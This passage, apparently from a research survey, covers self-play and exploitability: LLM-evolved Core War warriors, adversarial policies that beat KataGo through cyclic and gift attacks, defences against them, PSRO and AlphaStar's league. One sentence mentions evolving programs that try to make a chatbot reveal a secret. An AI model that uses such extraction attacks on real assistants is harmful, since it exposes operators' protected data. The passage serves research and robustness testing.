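The full method is close to a hall of fame, except that a candidate meets all the earlier champions at once instead of a random sample of them. Kumar and colleagues also ran versions in which a candidate meets only the last K champions. With K = 1, the method becomes the simplest form of self-play.

A warrior's score, or *fitness*, depends on how long it survives and how many others survive with it:

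Fitness(i) = Σ (N/T) × Aᵢ(τ) / Σⱼ Aⱼ(τ), summed over the steps τ = 1 to T

N is the number of warriors and T the number of steps. Aᵢ(τ) is 1 if warrior i is alive at step τ and 0 if not, so the sum over j is the number of survivors at that step. Each step is worth N/T points, which the surviving warriors share equally.

In a duel, a warrior that kills its opponent halfway through earns 1.5 points, 0.5 in the first half and 1 in the second, and its opponent earns 0.5. If both survive to the end, each earns 1. A losing warrior earns more the longer it survives, which gives some protection against loss of signal because the search can still tell candidates apart when none of them can win. Luck in placement affects the result, so the score is an average over 20 battles.

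To find each round's champion, Kumar and colleagues use *MAP-Elites*, an algorithm published by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune in 2015. It sorts warriors into a grid according to their behaviour. One axis is the number of processes a warrior starts, and the other is the number of memory cells it uses. Each square of the grid holds only the best warrior found so far with that behaviour. The algorithm repeats these steps:

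1. Pick a warrior at random from the grid.
2. Have the language model change it.
3. Run the new warrior in the simulator to measure its fitness and find its square.
4. Put it in that square if the square is empty or if it outscores the current occupant.

A warrior that starts thousands of processes therefore never competes for a square with one that starts only a few. A weak warrior can survive because it has few rivals in its square, and later changes may turn it into a strong one. To test whether this variety matters, Kumar and colleagues made all candidates compete for a single square. The champions' scores dropped significantly, especially in later rounds.

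The language model acts as the *mutation operator*, the part of an evolutionary search that produces variations. Each request to the model includes a short manual of Redcode, some example programs and the warrior to change. Most random edits to a warrior would produce a program that doesn't work. The model's edits are much more likely to work because it was trained on code.

### What happened over many rounds

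Kumar and colleagues started 96 runs, each from a different human-written warrior, and repeated them with different values of K up to 10. They tested the champions in duels against 317 held-out human-written warriors. They define a warrior's *generality* as the share of these opponents that it beats or ties.

Average generality rose over the rounds for every value of K. The search had not trained on the test warriors, so this rise is evidence of global progress that the scores between champions could not have provided. One of Kumar and colleagues' example evolved warriors beats 80% of the human-written ones, but they chose it for its strength.

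It is less clear that the changing opponents caused the rise. Generality rose even with K = 1, where a warrior faces only the latest champion. One possible reason is that every round starts with all the earlier champions in the grid, so the search can still build on old strategies after they are no longer opponents. Because of this seeding, later warriors also build on more rounds of search. The runs against a fixed opponent lasted only one round, so they don't show how much a longer search alone would have achieved. Generality also counts ties, so it can rise when warriors get better at surviving but not at winning.

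The second result is that, over the rounds, warriors from the 96 runs came to behave more alike, although each run had started from a different warrior, while their source code remained about as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues describe a warrior's behaviour by its list of scores against the human-written opponents. To measure how varied the source code was, they converted each program into a list of numbers with a text-embedding model, which places similar texts close together. They compare this result to the separate evolution of wings in birds and bats.

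The convergence is weak. It doesn't appear in every run and becomes visible only when many runs are combined. The fitted trend is logarithmic, so rounds 10 to 100 would bring only as much convergence as rounds 1 to 10. Kumar and colleagues estimate that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

Within each run, champions also changed less from one round to the next. Kumar and colleagues partly expected this because, as with a growing hall of fame, each new champion changes the task less than the one before. The newest champion is one of two opponents in the second round, but one of ten in the tenth. The researchers consider the convergence between runs more surprising, because the runs do not share opponents, and suggest that Core War draws warriors towards a single general-purpose behaviour.

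This convergence has other possible explanations. Greater strength alone can make the lists of scores more alike, since any two warriors that quickly beat nearly every opponent will have similar lists, however they win. All the runs also used the same small model with the same instructions, so the way that model tends to write code may have made the warriors more alike. Larger models did not perform significantly better in preliminary tests, but this does not show whether their warriors would converge on the same behaviour. The finding about source code is also uncertain, because a text embedding can reflect differences in names and comments that do not affect how a program plays.

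Third, Kumar and colleagues counted 77% fewer cycles of three among the champions with K = 10 than with K = 1.

Much of this follows from the training objective. If every champion beat all its predecessors, there could be no cycles, because the newest of any three would beat the other two. The search rewards warriors for doing well against their predecessors when K = 10, but uses only the latest predecessor when K = 1. The fall in cycles is still a real finding, because the search could have failed to find warriors that beat their predecessors, and because training used battles among many warriors while cycles were counted in duels. But it is evidence only of historical progress. A champion that beats all its ancestors may still lose to a program written to beat it. Battles against the human-written warriors don't test for this, because the people who wrote them had never seen the champions.

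## Equilibria that hold only within a pool of opponents

A bot that beats every opponent in its pool may still lose heavily to a program that someone writes specifically to beat it. *Exploitability* measures how heavily. For a strategy σ, which may be a single bot or a mix,

exploitability(σ) = max_b u(b, σ) − v

Here u(b, σ) is opponent b's average payoff against σ, the maximum runs over all possible opponents, and v is the payoff that the opponent's side can guarantee itself by playing an equilibrium strategy. In a zero-sum game where both sides choose from the same bots, v is 0. Exploitability is then never negative, and is 0 only if σ is an equilibrium strategy.

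In an equilibrium of the whole game, no player can gain by switching to any other possible program. In an equilibrium of a pool, no player can gain by switching to another program in the pool, but switching to one outside it might help. Core War has an equilibrium of the whole game because only finitely many programs fit into the core. Nobody can compute it, so any equilibrium that researchers compute holds only among the programs found so far.

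### Adding a fourth bot

Among the three Core War bots, the equilibrium mix is about 41% bomber, 18% scanner and 41% replicator, and none of the three gains against it. Suppose an author now writes a fourth bot, which wins 60% of its matches against the bomber and the replicator and 50% against the scanner. Against the mix it wins

0.41 × 60% + 0.18 × 50% + 0.41 × 60% ≈ 58%

which is a payoff of 0.16. The table shows how exploitable several strategies are before and after the fourth bot arrives.

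| Strategy | Exploitability among three bots | Exploitability among four bots |
|---|---|---|
| Always the bomber | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Always the scanner | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Always the replicator | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Each of the three a third of the time | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Equilibrium mix of the three | 0 | 0.16 |
| Always the fourth bot | – | 0 |

Adding the fourth bot takes the equilibrium mix from perfectly safe to worse than choosing among the original three at random. The mix was calculated only from results among those three, so it offers no protection against any other bot. Always playing the fourth bot is an equilibrium of the larger pool, but it would no longer be one if someone added a fifth bot that beat it.

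Adding opponents can raise a strategy's exploitability but never lower it, as long as v stays at 0. Exploitability measured against a limited set of opponents is therefore a lower bound. In games too large for an exact calculation, researchers usually freeze the player and train a new opponent against it. The new opponent's winnings are also a lower bound, since better training might have produced a stronger opponent.

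### Specialists in Core War

A pool of programs can perform very differently from its individual members. In a single-round experiment, Kumar and colleagues took 294 human-written warriors and, for each one, ran a separate 1,000-step search for a warrior that beats it. Of the human-written warriors, 89.1% lost to at least one of the resulting specialists, and 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one. But a single specialist beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average.

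An author could achieve the 96.3% only by knowing the opponent before choosing a warrior. Otherwise, a typical specialist is a poor choice. On average, human-written warriors must beat or tie at least half of the others, because at least one side does so in every pairing. The average specialist is therefore weaker overall than the average warrior in the group that the specialists can collectively beat.

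Kumar and colleagues attribute this to over-specialisation, though some specialists may have stopped improving early because a search against a weak opponent gives little reward for further strength. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) describe the same risk in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. A search for game-playing code against a fixed opponent may fit the code to that opponent's particular flaws, so they replace the opponent with the current champion once progress levels off.

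The experiment also gives a lower bound on how exploitable the human-written warriors are. Almost nine out of ten lost to at least one specialist, and each specialist took only a small language model and one short search to produce. When the model wrote warriors without a search, with eight attempts at each, those warriors together beat only 22.1% of the human-written ones.

### An attack on superhuman Go programs

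The human-written warriors came from many programmers of varying skill. A program that already plays far better than any person is a harder test. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tests KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations and learned by playing against itself. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

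Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot read its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access. The researchers also assumed that KataGo stays fixed and doesn't learn from its losses. During a game, the attacking program, or *adversary*, can only make legal moves.

The adversary learned much as KataGo had, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from its own moves, and it used KataGo's network to predict replies when it looked ahead. Because it started from random weights, it would have lost nearly every game against the full program and had little signal to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

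Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. Training it took 20.4 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It exploited a quirk of the scoring rules for computer Go by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version.

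They repeated the attack on the repaired program and obtained a second adversary, which is much harder to stop. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The attack is called the *cyclic attack* because of the ring and is unrelated to cycles of strategies. Training the adversary took about 2,223 processor days, or 14% of the amount used to train KataGo.

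The adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired network when that network played without search. Against the original KataGo, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. More search helps KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

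The adversary is nevertheless a bad Go player. It beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human amateurs, but those amateurs beat the adversary, so the results form a cycle. Wang and colleagues point out that this is unexpected under the spinning-top hypothesis, which predicts mostly transitive results among very strong players. The hypothesis could still be true near perfect play if KataGo, though superhuman, is far from perfect.

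Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the adversary had learned to predict KataGo's moves rather than theirs. People can adapt the attack better than the adversary can. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

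### Why self-play had missed it

Wang and colleagues expect a program in self-play to discover the exploits that are easy to find and then learn to avoid them. Any weakness that remains must be one that the program rarely exploits when it plays against itself.

In self-play, both sides use the same network and so make the same misjudgements. If the network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, the side that could attack it does not try, and the game ends without the capture that would have corrected the rating. The adversary avoided this problem because it learned its own evaluation of positions from games against KataGo, and a reward for winning reinforced the moves that worked.

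In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) offer a similar explanation. They suggest that playing only an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration, so the program settles on a way of judging groups that fails for rings. They also cite KataGo's developer, David Wu, who suspected the network's design. KataGo uses a *convolutional* network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Such a network may learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that test may fail on a ring that stretches across the board.

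### Attempts to repair the weakness

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program, because a program that beats the old adversary may have learned to counter only that adversary.

KataGo's developers had already tried the first defence. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting versions defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that line of adversaries further, and the result beat KataGo's strongest version from May 2024 in 75% of games at 4,096 positions per move.

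They also found an unrelated attack on the December 2023 version. In this *gift attack*, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, well above the number at which that version becomes superhuman. More search protects KataGo better against this attack than against the cyclic one.

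For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran a nine-round arms race. In each round, they trained the defender until its results against the latest adversary levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved defender. The defender played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so that it would still play ordinary Go well. With a modest amount of search, defenders could usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds.

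This was historical progress, but it did not carry over to new opponents. Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 positions per move, again by capturing a ring, although its training took only 5% as much compute as the defender's. At 4,096 positions it won 4%, so the defence did make the program harder to attack. The defence also weakened the program in ordinary play, where the original KataGo beat the final defender in 66% of their games.

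The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play to roughly the level of top professionals. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it, and a retrained one won 78% even when the transformer examined 65,536 positions per move. The convolutional design therefore cannot be the sole cause of the vulnerability.

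The table compares the main attacks. It shows how much training each adversary took, including the training of any earlier adversary it was built on, as a share of the defended program's training.

| Program attacked | Cost of the adversary | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | 10% | 97% at 4,096 positions per move |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on ring positions | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
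| Defender after nine rounds, against the last adversary in the series | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| Defender after nine rounds, against a fresh adversary | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

The 10% for the first attack is lower than Wang and colleagues' 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimated that training KataGo took more compute. The 467% is high mostly because they trained the transformer only briefly. Training the transformer took 563 processor days, and adapting the old adversary to it took about 410.

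In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. This reduced the probability of a successful cyclic attack from 70% to 24% on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. Those games come from the original adversary, so the result shows better resistance to a known attack but not how the network would fare against a new one. The KataGo project mentions on its *Extra Networks* page that training to fix blind spots and misjudged positions was still going on in 2025. Tseng and colleagues' results therefore remain the best guide to what a freshly trained adversary can do, although they are from 2024 and KataGo has changed since.

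### From self-play to brittleness

The Go results are the strongest support for a more general argument, which has four premises:

1. In self-play, a program learns only from games against itself and its relatives.
2. Those games leave out situations that a different opponent could bring about.
3. What the program learns does not carry over reliably to the missing situations.
4. An opponent can find such a situation, and steer play into it, for much less than it cost to train the program.

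If all four are true, a program can beat everyone in its pool and still be brittle. The first is true by definition, but whether the others are true depends on the game and the training method.

Some forms of self-play cover the whole game in theory. In *fictitious play*, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of its opponent's past strategies, and in two-player zero-sum games these averages approach an equilibrium. The proof assumes that each response is an exact best response among all strategies in the game. In practice, a learning procedure finds only approximate best responses, and it may fail to cover the same situations every time.

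Other methods do make programs harder to exploit. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained a program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on how often a digit appears in everyone's hidden hands. Their method is related to the "follow the regularized leader" rules that circle around the equilibrium, but it modifies the game's rewards so that convergence can be proved for two players. In a three-player version, they trained opponents against frozen copies of the program. The opponents earned about 1.0 units per round against a very early copy, but only about 0.25 against later ones. This decline is encouraging because the proof does not cover three players. But the program was still losing to a trained opponent, and 0.25 is only a lower bound on what the best opponent could earn.

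*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training methods in the fighting game Street Fighter. Programs trained with both players learning were generally harder to exploit than one trained as a single player, but a newly trained opponent eventually beat every one of them more than half the time.

There is good evidence that what Go programs learn from some versions of the cyclic attack carries over poorly to others. Programs trained to defend against the attack handled the versions they had trained on but lost to new ones. People find the different versions about equally easy to defend against, usually by capturing the adversary's stones inside the ring before it closes its trap.

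Self-play may not be the cause. Ju and colleagues trained their 19-by-19 Go networks on a million human games, without self-play, and their purely convolutional network was the one with the 70% attack probability. Large surrounded rings are presumably rare in human games too. The underlying problem may be that a network learns little about situations that are rare in its training data, whatever the source of the data. Self-play would then be one way of producing such gaps, and a particularly misleading one, because the program's results against other versions of itself keep improving while the gaps remain.

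The amount of computation needed for an attack varies most. The Go adversary that needed the least took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, but it worked only against a program with little or no search, and one added rule defeated it. New attacks on the defended programs took more computation, and some failed once the program searched more deeply. These results support the claim that strength within a pool doesn't guarantee low exploitability, but they don't show that every strong program has a weakness that can be found with little computation.

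### Whether a hidden weakness matters

One could reply that a weakness may not matter if no realistic opponent can find it. No program or person plays Go perfectly, so they all have weaknesses. KataGo had been available for about three years and had many users, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Similarly, the equilibrium mix of the three Core War bots is safe if they are the only opponents, even if a fourth bot could beat it.

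Opponents also don't always use a known weakness. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, lost the first game of a July 2026 match against KataGo and won the next two. Shin had a two-stone handicap, worth a lead of about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Shin played the second game cautiously, choosing a large standard opening that left less of the board open and then protecting his lead, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). This was ordinary Go, so the match gives little evidence about whether the cyclic attack still works.

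The reply is weaker when an attack is easy to copy. Finding the cyclic attack took thousands of processor days, but once it was found, a person could learn it from game records and use it against programs whose networks nobody outside the company could inspect. Whether an opponent is realistic therefore depends on what others have published as well as on the opponent's skill and resources.

Tseng and colleagues propose three measures that help to decide such cases:

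- *Human robustness* asks whether a program makes losing blunders that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. None of their defended programs passed this test.
- *Training-compute robustness* is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games.
- *Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly the program's results against an adversary improve when it has more time to think.

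Testing can partly answer the question for a particular bot. A tester could freeze the bot, give independent authors the access and resources that real opponents would have, and record how their win rates rise as they use more resources. The weakness matters if the authors need few resources to exploit it, or if one author's attack works for everyone else. If win rates stay low even with far more resources than opponents would realistically have, the reply is stronger, though someone may still find an attack that needs fewer.

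How much a successful attack matters also depends on whether the bot's author can respond. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and in their nine-round arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. An author who can revise a bot after each defeat may be able to tolerate an occasional new exploit. If the bot has to stay unchanged, or if a single loss would be very damaging, the author has to find the weakness before an opponent does.

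## Training against a population instead of the latest opponent

An author who trains each new bot against a whole pool has to decide how much weight each opponent gets and then find a bot that does well against that mix. The second step uses a *response oracle*, which is any procedure that takes a mix of opponents and returns an approximate best response. It can be an exact calculation, a neural network in training, a language model that writes code, or a person.

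### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951 as a way to calculate equilibria. With a single pool of bots, it works as follows:

1. Keep a list of every bot chosen so far, including repeats.
2. Find the best response to an opponent drawn at random from the list.
3. Add that bot to the list and go back to step 2.

Suppose an author starts with the Core War scanner. The best response is the bomber, as in simple self-play. After the author adds it to the list, the bomber is still the best response to the two programs together, since it gains 0.46 against the scanner and breaks even against itself. The author adds the bomber five times before the replicator becomes the better choice, then adds the replicator seven times before the scanner becomes the best response again. The cycle continues, but each addition changes the overall proportions less. After 13 entries, the average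 mix loses at most 0.07 per match to any of the three bots. After 110 entries, it loses at most 0.02.

In two-player zero-sum games, the average mix approaches an equilibrium. Later versions of the theorem allow approximate best responses, as long as the errors shrink to zero. The guarantee covers only the mix, because the newest bot is always a bomber, a scanner or a replicator, and one of the other two beats it. To benefit from the guarantee, the author has to draw a bot at random from the list before each match.

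Fictitious play is slow, and most of the entries in the example are copies. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that it sets the bots' weights without regard to which bots are on the list, so it can correct the proportions only by producing the same responses again.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues' own method, *policy-space response oracles* or PSRO, calculates the weights from match results:

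1. Play the bots in the pool against each other and fill in the payoff table.
2. Calculate a mix from the table, usually its Nash equilibrium.
3. Have the oracle search for a best response to that mix.
4. Add the new bot to the pool and go back to step 1. Stop when the oracle finds nothing that beats the mix, or when the budget runs out.

Several older methods differ from this only in step 2. Simple self-play puts all the weight on the newest bot, and fictitious play weights every bot equally. The *double oracle* algorithm of 2003 uses equilibrium weights and exact best responses.

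PSRO starts with the scanner and adds the bomber. The equilibrium between these two is to always play the bomber, so PSRO adds the replicator next. The table now contains all three, and its equilibrium is the familiar mix of 41% bomber, 18% scanner and 41% replicator. Fictitious play needed more than a hundred entries to come close to this mix.

Suppose the oracle finds the fourth bot from the previous section, which wins 58% of its matches against this mix. The author plays it against each member of the pool and enters the results in the table. No bot in the pool beats it, so the new equilibrium puts all the weight on the fourth bot, and the oracle's next task is to beat that bot alone.

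Suppose the oracle returns a fifth bot, which wins 60% of its matches against the fourth bot, 30% against the bomber, and half against the other two. In simple self-play, the author would switch to the fifth bot and be vulnerable to the bomber again. PSRO keeps the bomber in the table, so the bomber regains its weight as soon as it is useful. The new equilibrium is 50% fourth bot, 25% fifth bot and 25% bomber.

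In this example, the oracle was not penalized for losing to the bomber while the fourth bot had all the weight. To address this weakness, Lanctot and colleagues give every bot in the pool a minimum weight. In one of their poker experiments, spreading 40% of the weight evenly over the pool worked best. With four bots, each would get at least 10%.

*Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) states that PSRO with equilibrium weights reaches an equilibrium of the whole game if the game is finite and the oracle has a non-zero chance of finding a strategy that beats the current mix whenever one exists. This guarantee is weak because PSRO may need a very large number of rounds. In rock-paper-scissors the pool has to contain every strategy before PSRO reaches the equilibrium, and in some classes of games the number of rounds can grow exponentially. An oracle that occasionally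 returned a random program would meet the condition in Core War, but it would take too long to be practical.

Oracles used in practice have fewer guarantees. Most PSRO systems use *reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network plays many games and training strengthens the choices that led to wins. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) warns that this procedure may not find a high-quality response, especially in complex tasks. According to *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019), PSRO's guarantees also do not hold beyond two-player zero-sum games. Filling in the payoff table also takes a lot of computation. A pool of 100 bots has 4,950 pairings, and each new bot adds at least 100 more. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies simulating these games as the part of the method that uses the most computation.

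Lanctot and colleagues tested a parallel, approximate version of PSRO in a game of laser tag. For comparison, they also trained pairs of networks together without a population, in several runs that differed only in their random seeds. On a small map, two networks from the same run scored 30.4 points between them, but networks from different runs scored only 20.0, a loss of 34%. On a larger map the loss was 72%. With the PSRO variant, the losses fell to 5.5% and 15%, so training against a mix made the networks depend much less on one partner. In two other games where coordination mattered less, even the networks trained without a population showed hardly any loss.

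In a small version of poker, PSRO reduced exploitability faster at first than a neural-network form of fictitious play, but fictitious play eventually reached a lower exploitability. PSRO won more from weak, fixed opponents. Lanctot and colleagues think this is because its oracles train specifically to find flaws in other players.

### Population-based training

Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced *population-based training* in 2017 as a way to tune neural networks while they learn:

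1. Train several networks in parallel, each with its own settings, such as how large its learning steps are.
2. Compare them from time to time, and overwrite a weak network with a copy of a stronger one.
3. Change the copy's settings slightly and continue training.

In a competitive game, the networks can also serve as each other's opponents. Jaderberg's group used this to train teams that reached human level at Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the population also evolved its own intermediate rewards. A win comes at the end of a long match, when it is hard to tell which actions caused it, so a network learns faster if it also earns points for useful events along the way.

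No theorem guarantees that population-based training reaches an equilibrium. It does not use a payoff table to calculate how much weight to give each opponent, and the strategies of overwritten networks may be lost unless someone archives those networks. If copying is frequent, the whole population can end up descending from one network. The practical benefits are that each network keeps learning with settings that suit the current stage of training and plays several opponents instead of one.

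Bighashdel and colleagues use the name more broadly, for any training against a population, and count PSRO as an example.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong players. The company compares its solution to practising with friends. A good training partner exposes the weaknesses of the player who wants to improve, and doesn't need to beat everyone to do so.

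The *league* contained twelve networks in training, divided among the game's three playable races:

- Three *main agents* aimed to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players of all kinds. The other 15% were against earlier main agents that they could no longer beat and past exploiters, or more self-play if there were none.
- Three *main exploiters* aimed only to beat the current main agents. When that was too hard, they practised on earlier versions.
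- Six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that beat the whole league.

The system regularly froze copies of all twelve and added them to the league, which grew to almost 900 players in 44 days. It added a copy of an exploiter once the exploiter won more than 70% of its games against its targets, or after a time limit. It then reset main exploiters to their starting weights, and did the same to league exploiters a quarter of the time, which encouraged both kinds to find new attacks. Exploiters did not have to be hard to beat, because they were there to give the main agents something to learn from.

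Vinyals and colleagues also changed how often past players appeared. Under equal weights, a new exploit in a league of 500 would make up only 0.2% of the games, and many other games would be against players that the agent always beats. They instead set the probability of meeting an opponent in proportion to

(1 − x)^p

where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p controls how strongly the schedule favours hard opponents. With p = 1 and three opponents that the agent beats 95%, 50% and 20% of the time, they make up about 4%, 37% and 59% of its games. For an agent that is struggling, the weights x(1 − x) favour opponents near its own level, and the same three get 10%, 55% and 35%.

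The researchers tested these choices in a simplified setting, with one map, one match-up and shorter training. They measured forgetting as an agent's lowest win rate against its own past versions, averaged over time.

| Training method | Elo of the main agents | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hard ones more often | 1273 | 70% |
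| Half self-play, half hard past versions | 1540 | 71% |
| The same, with main exploiters | 1693 | – |
| The same, with both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | – |

Pure self-play produced agents rated almost as high as those from the best method without exploiters, but they forgot far more. Training equally against all past versions prevented most of the forgetting but produced the weakest agents. Adding exploiters raised the rating by another 284 points, equivalent to winning about 84% of games against an agent trained without them. A separate measure of the whole league's resistance to exploitation rose from 6% to 62%.

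The full system placed above 99.8% of ranked human players on the official game server. It played there under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not prepare for it, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that the result does not measure how exploitable it would be in repeated play. The league also has no convergence theorem of its own. Fictitious play's guarantee assumes equal weights on all past strategies, whereas the league uses unequal weights to speed up learning.

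### Language models as oracles

A language model can replace the neural network in step 3 of PSRO. Because the opponents are programs too, the model can read their code before it writes a response.

*Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play* (Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on checkers with a method called LLM-PSRO. Each run started with three bots written by a small open model, CodeLlama-7b. In every round, each pair of bots played 1,000 games, and the program used fictitious play to approximate the equilibrium of the table of results. It then assembled a *mixture bot*, which picks one of the bots at random before each game and plays as that bot. The model received the mixture bot's full code and wrote several candidates to beat it. The candidate with the highest win rate over 1,000 games joined the pool.

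After five rounds, the three original bots made up three eighths of the pool, but the equilibrium gave them only about a quarter of the weight, averaged over 20 runs. Bachrach and colleagues conclude that the later bots were better. This is plausible, but all the evidence comes from inside the pool. The model wrote each new bot to beat its predecessors, so the original bots' weight could fall without the new ones being any better against outside opponents. The method also adds the best candidate even if it loses to the mixture. Checkers would have allowed a much stricter test, because researchers solved the game in 2007 and showed that perfect play ends in a draw.

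Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, asked how much it matters which old programs the search keeps. They compared three variants:

- *Vanilla* keeps one program per side. The model sees both programs and the score between them, and tries to improve each in turn.
- *Novelty search* keeps every program that the model judges to be new, however badly it plays.
- *Quality-diversity* also keeps new kinds of program. If a program resembles an existing one, the two compete and only the better stays. This is close to the MAP-Elites method used in Digital Red Queen, but the model decides what counts as new, so nobody has to define a grid.

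A fourth procedure, the *open-loop* baseline, asked the model for a new program without reporting any scores.

They tested all four procedures on Car Tag, in which a fast pursuer that turns slowly has 1,000 time steps to catch a slower evader that can turn freely. Each procedure used GPT-4o to write 250 programs per side. Many programs used established techniques from other fields, such as filters that estimate an opponent's movements from noisy data. The best pursuers searched through possible future moves. The best evaders were simpler and mostly predicted where the pursuer was heading, then moved away.

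In a tournament between the best programs from each procedure, only quality-diversity produced both strong pursuers and strong evaders. However, vanilla produced the highest-rated evader, and the open-loop baseline produced a good pursuer. The differences were not statistically significant. Dharna and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had already learned good control programs from its training data, which would leave little for the search to add.

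Quality-diversity scored highest on a measure that combines strength with variety. This measure places programs on a map using numerical summaries of their source code. The two archive methods use the same kind of summary to look for similar programs, which gave them an advantage, so the result doesn't show that the programs would be harder to beat.

Feedback made a clearer difference in a second game, in which attacking programs try to make a chatbot reveal a secret and defending programs try to stop them. All three variants that received scores did much better than the open-loop baseline, though none overcame a defence that combined several safeguards.

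### Average return and worst loss

In Code-Space Response Oracles, Hennes and colleagues use a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the PSRO oracle. In each round, the model receives either the code of the bots in the equilibrium mix or a written summary of how they play, and writes a bot in response. After 20 rounds, the equilibrium mix plays 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors against each of 43 bots from old programming contests, none of which took part in training.

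Each throw is worth one point. The *average return* is the mean score against the 43 bots, and the *worst loss* is the score conceded to the most damaging bot. The worst loss is a lower bound on exploitability.

The first four rows below use the three oracles introduced earlier: a single attempt, up to ten rewrites of a losing bot, and an evolutionary search. Hennes and colleagues used DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system for the evolutionary search.

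| Method | Average return | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Rewriting, with opponents' code | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Single attempt, with summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| Single attempt, no information on opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| PSRO with a neural network as oracle | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Language model choosing every throw itself | 193.2 | 67.2 |

The evolutionary search lost least to its most dangerous opponent but earned less than a third as much on average as the rewriting oracle. Hennes and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards an oracle for scoring well against the current equilibrium mix. Weak bots lose their weight in that mix as stronger ones arrive. A bot that always throws rock would soon drop out, and an oracle would then gain nothing from being able to take 1,000 points off it. It would still gain from being hard to predict,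 because the remaining opponents are good at prediction. An oracle that searches harder therefore moves further towards play that is safe but earns little.

The row without information on opponents fits this explanation. When the model has no information about the pool, it writes programs that look for patterns and exploit them. These programs earn a good return from weak opponents but lose more than 600 points to at least one contest bot. The ability to exploit weak players seems to come largely from the model's existing knowledge, and the pool seems mainly to make its programs more cautious.

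A cautious strategy can also earn well. In 100-hand matches of the same small poker game that Lanctot and colleagues used, the evolutionary search had the highest average return of the three oracles, 49.3, and the lowest worst loss, 4.4. An equilibrium strategy earns nothing on average in rock-paper-scissors, whoever the opponent is, but in poker it wins money from a player who always calls or always folds. The equilibrium strategy averaged 39.8 in this test. However, the test used only three opponents, and two of them were those very simple players.

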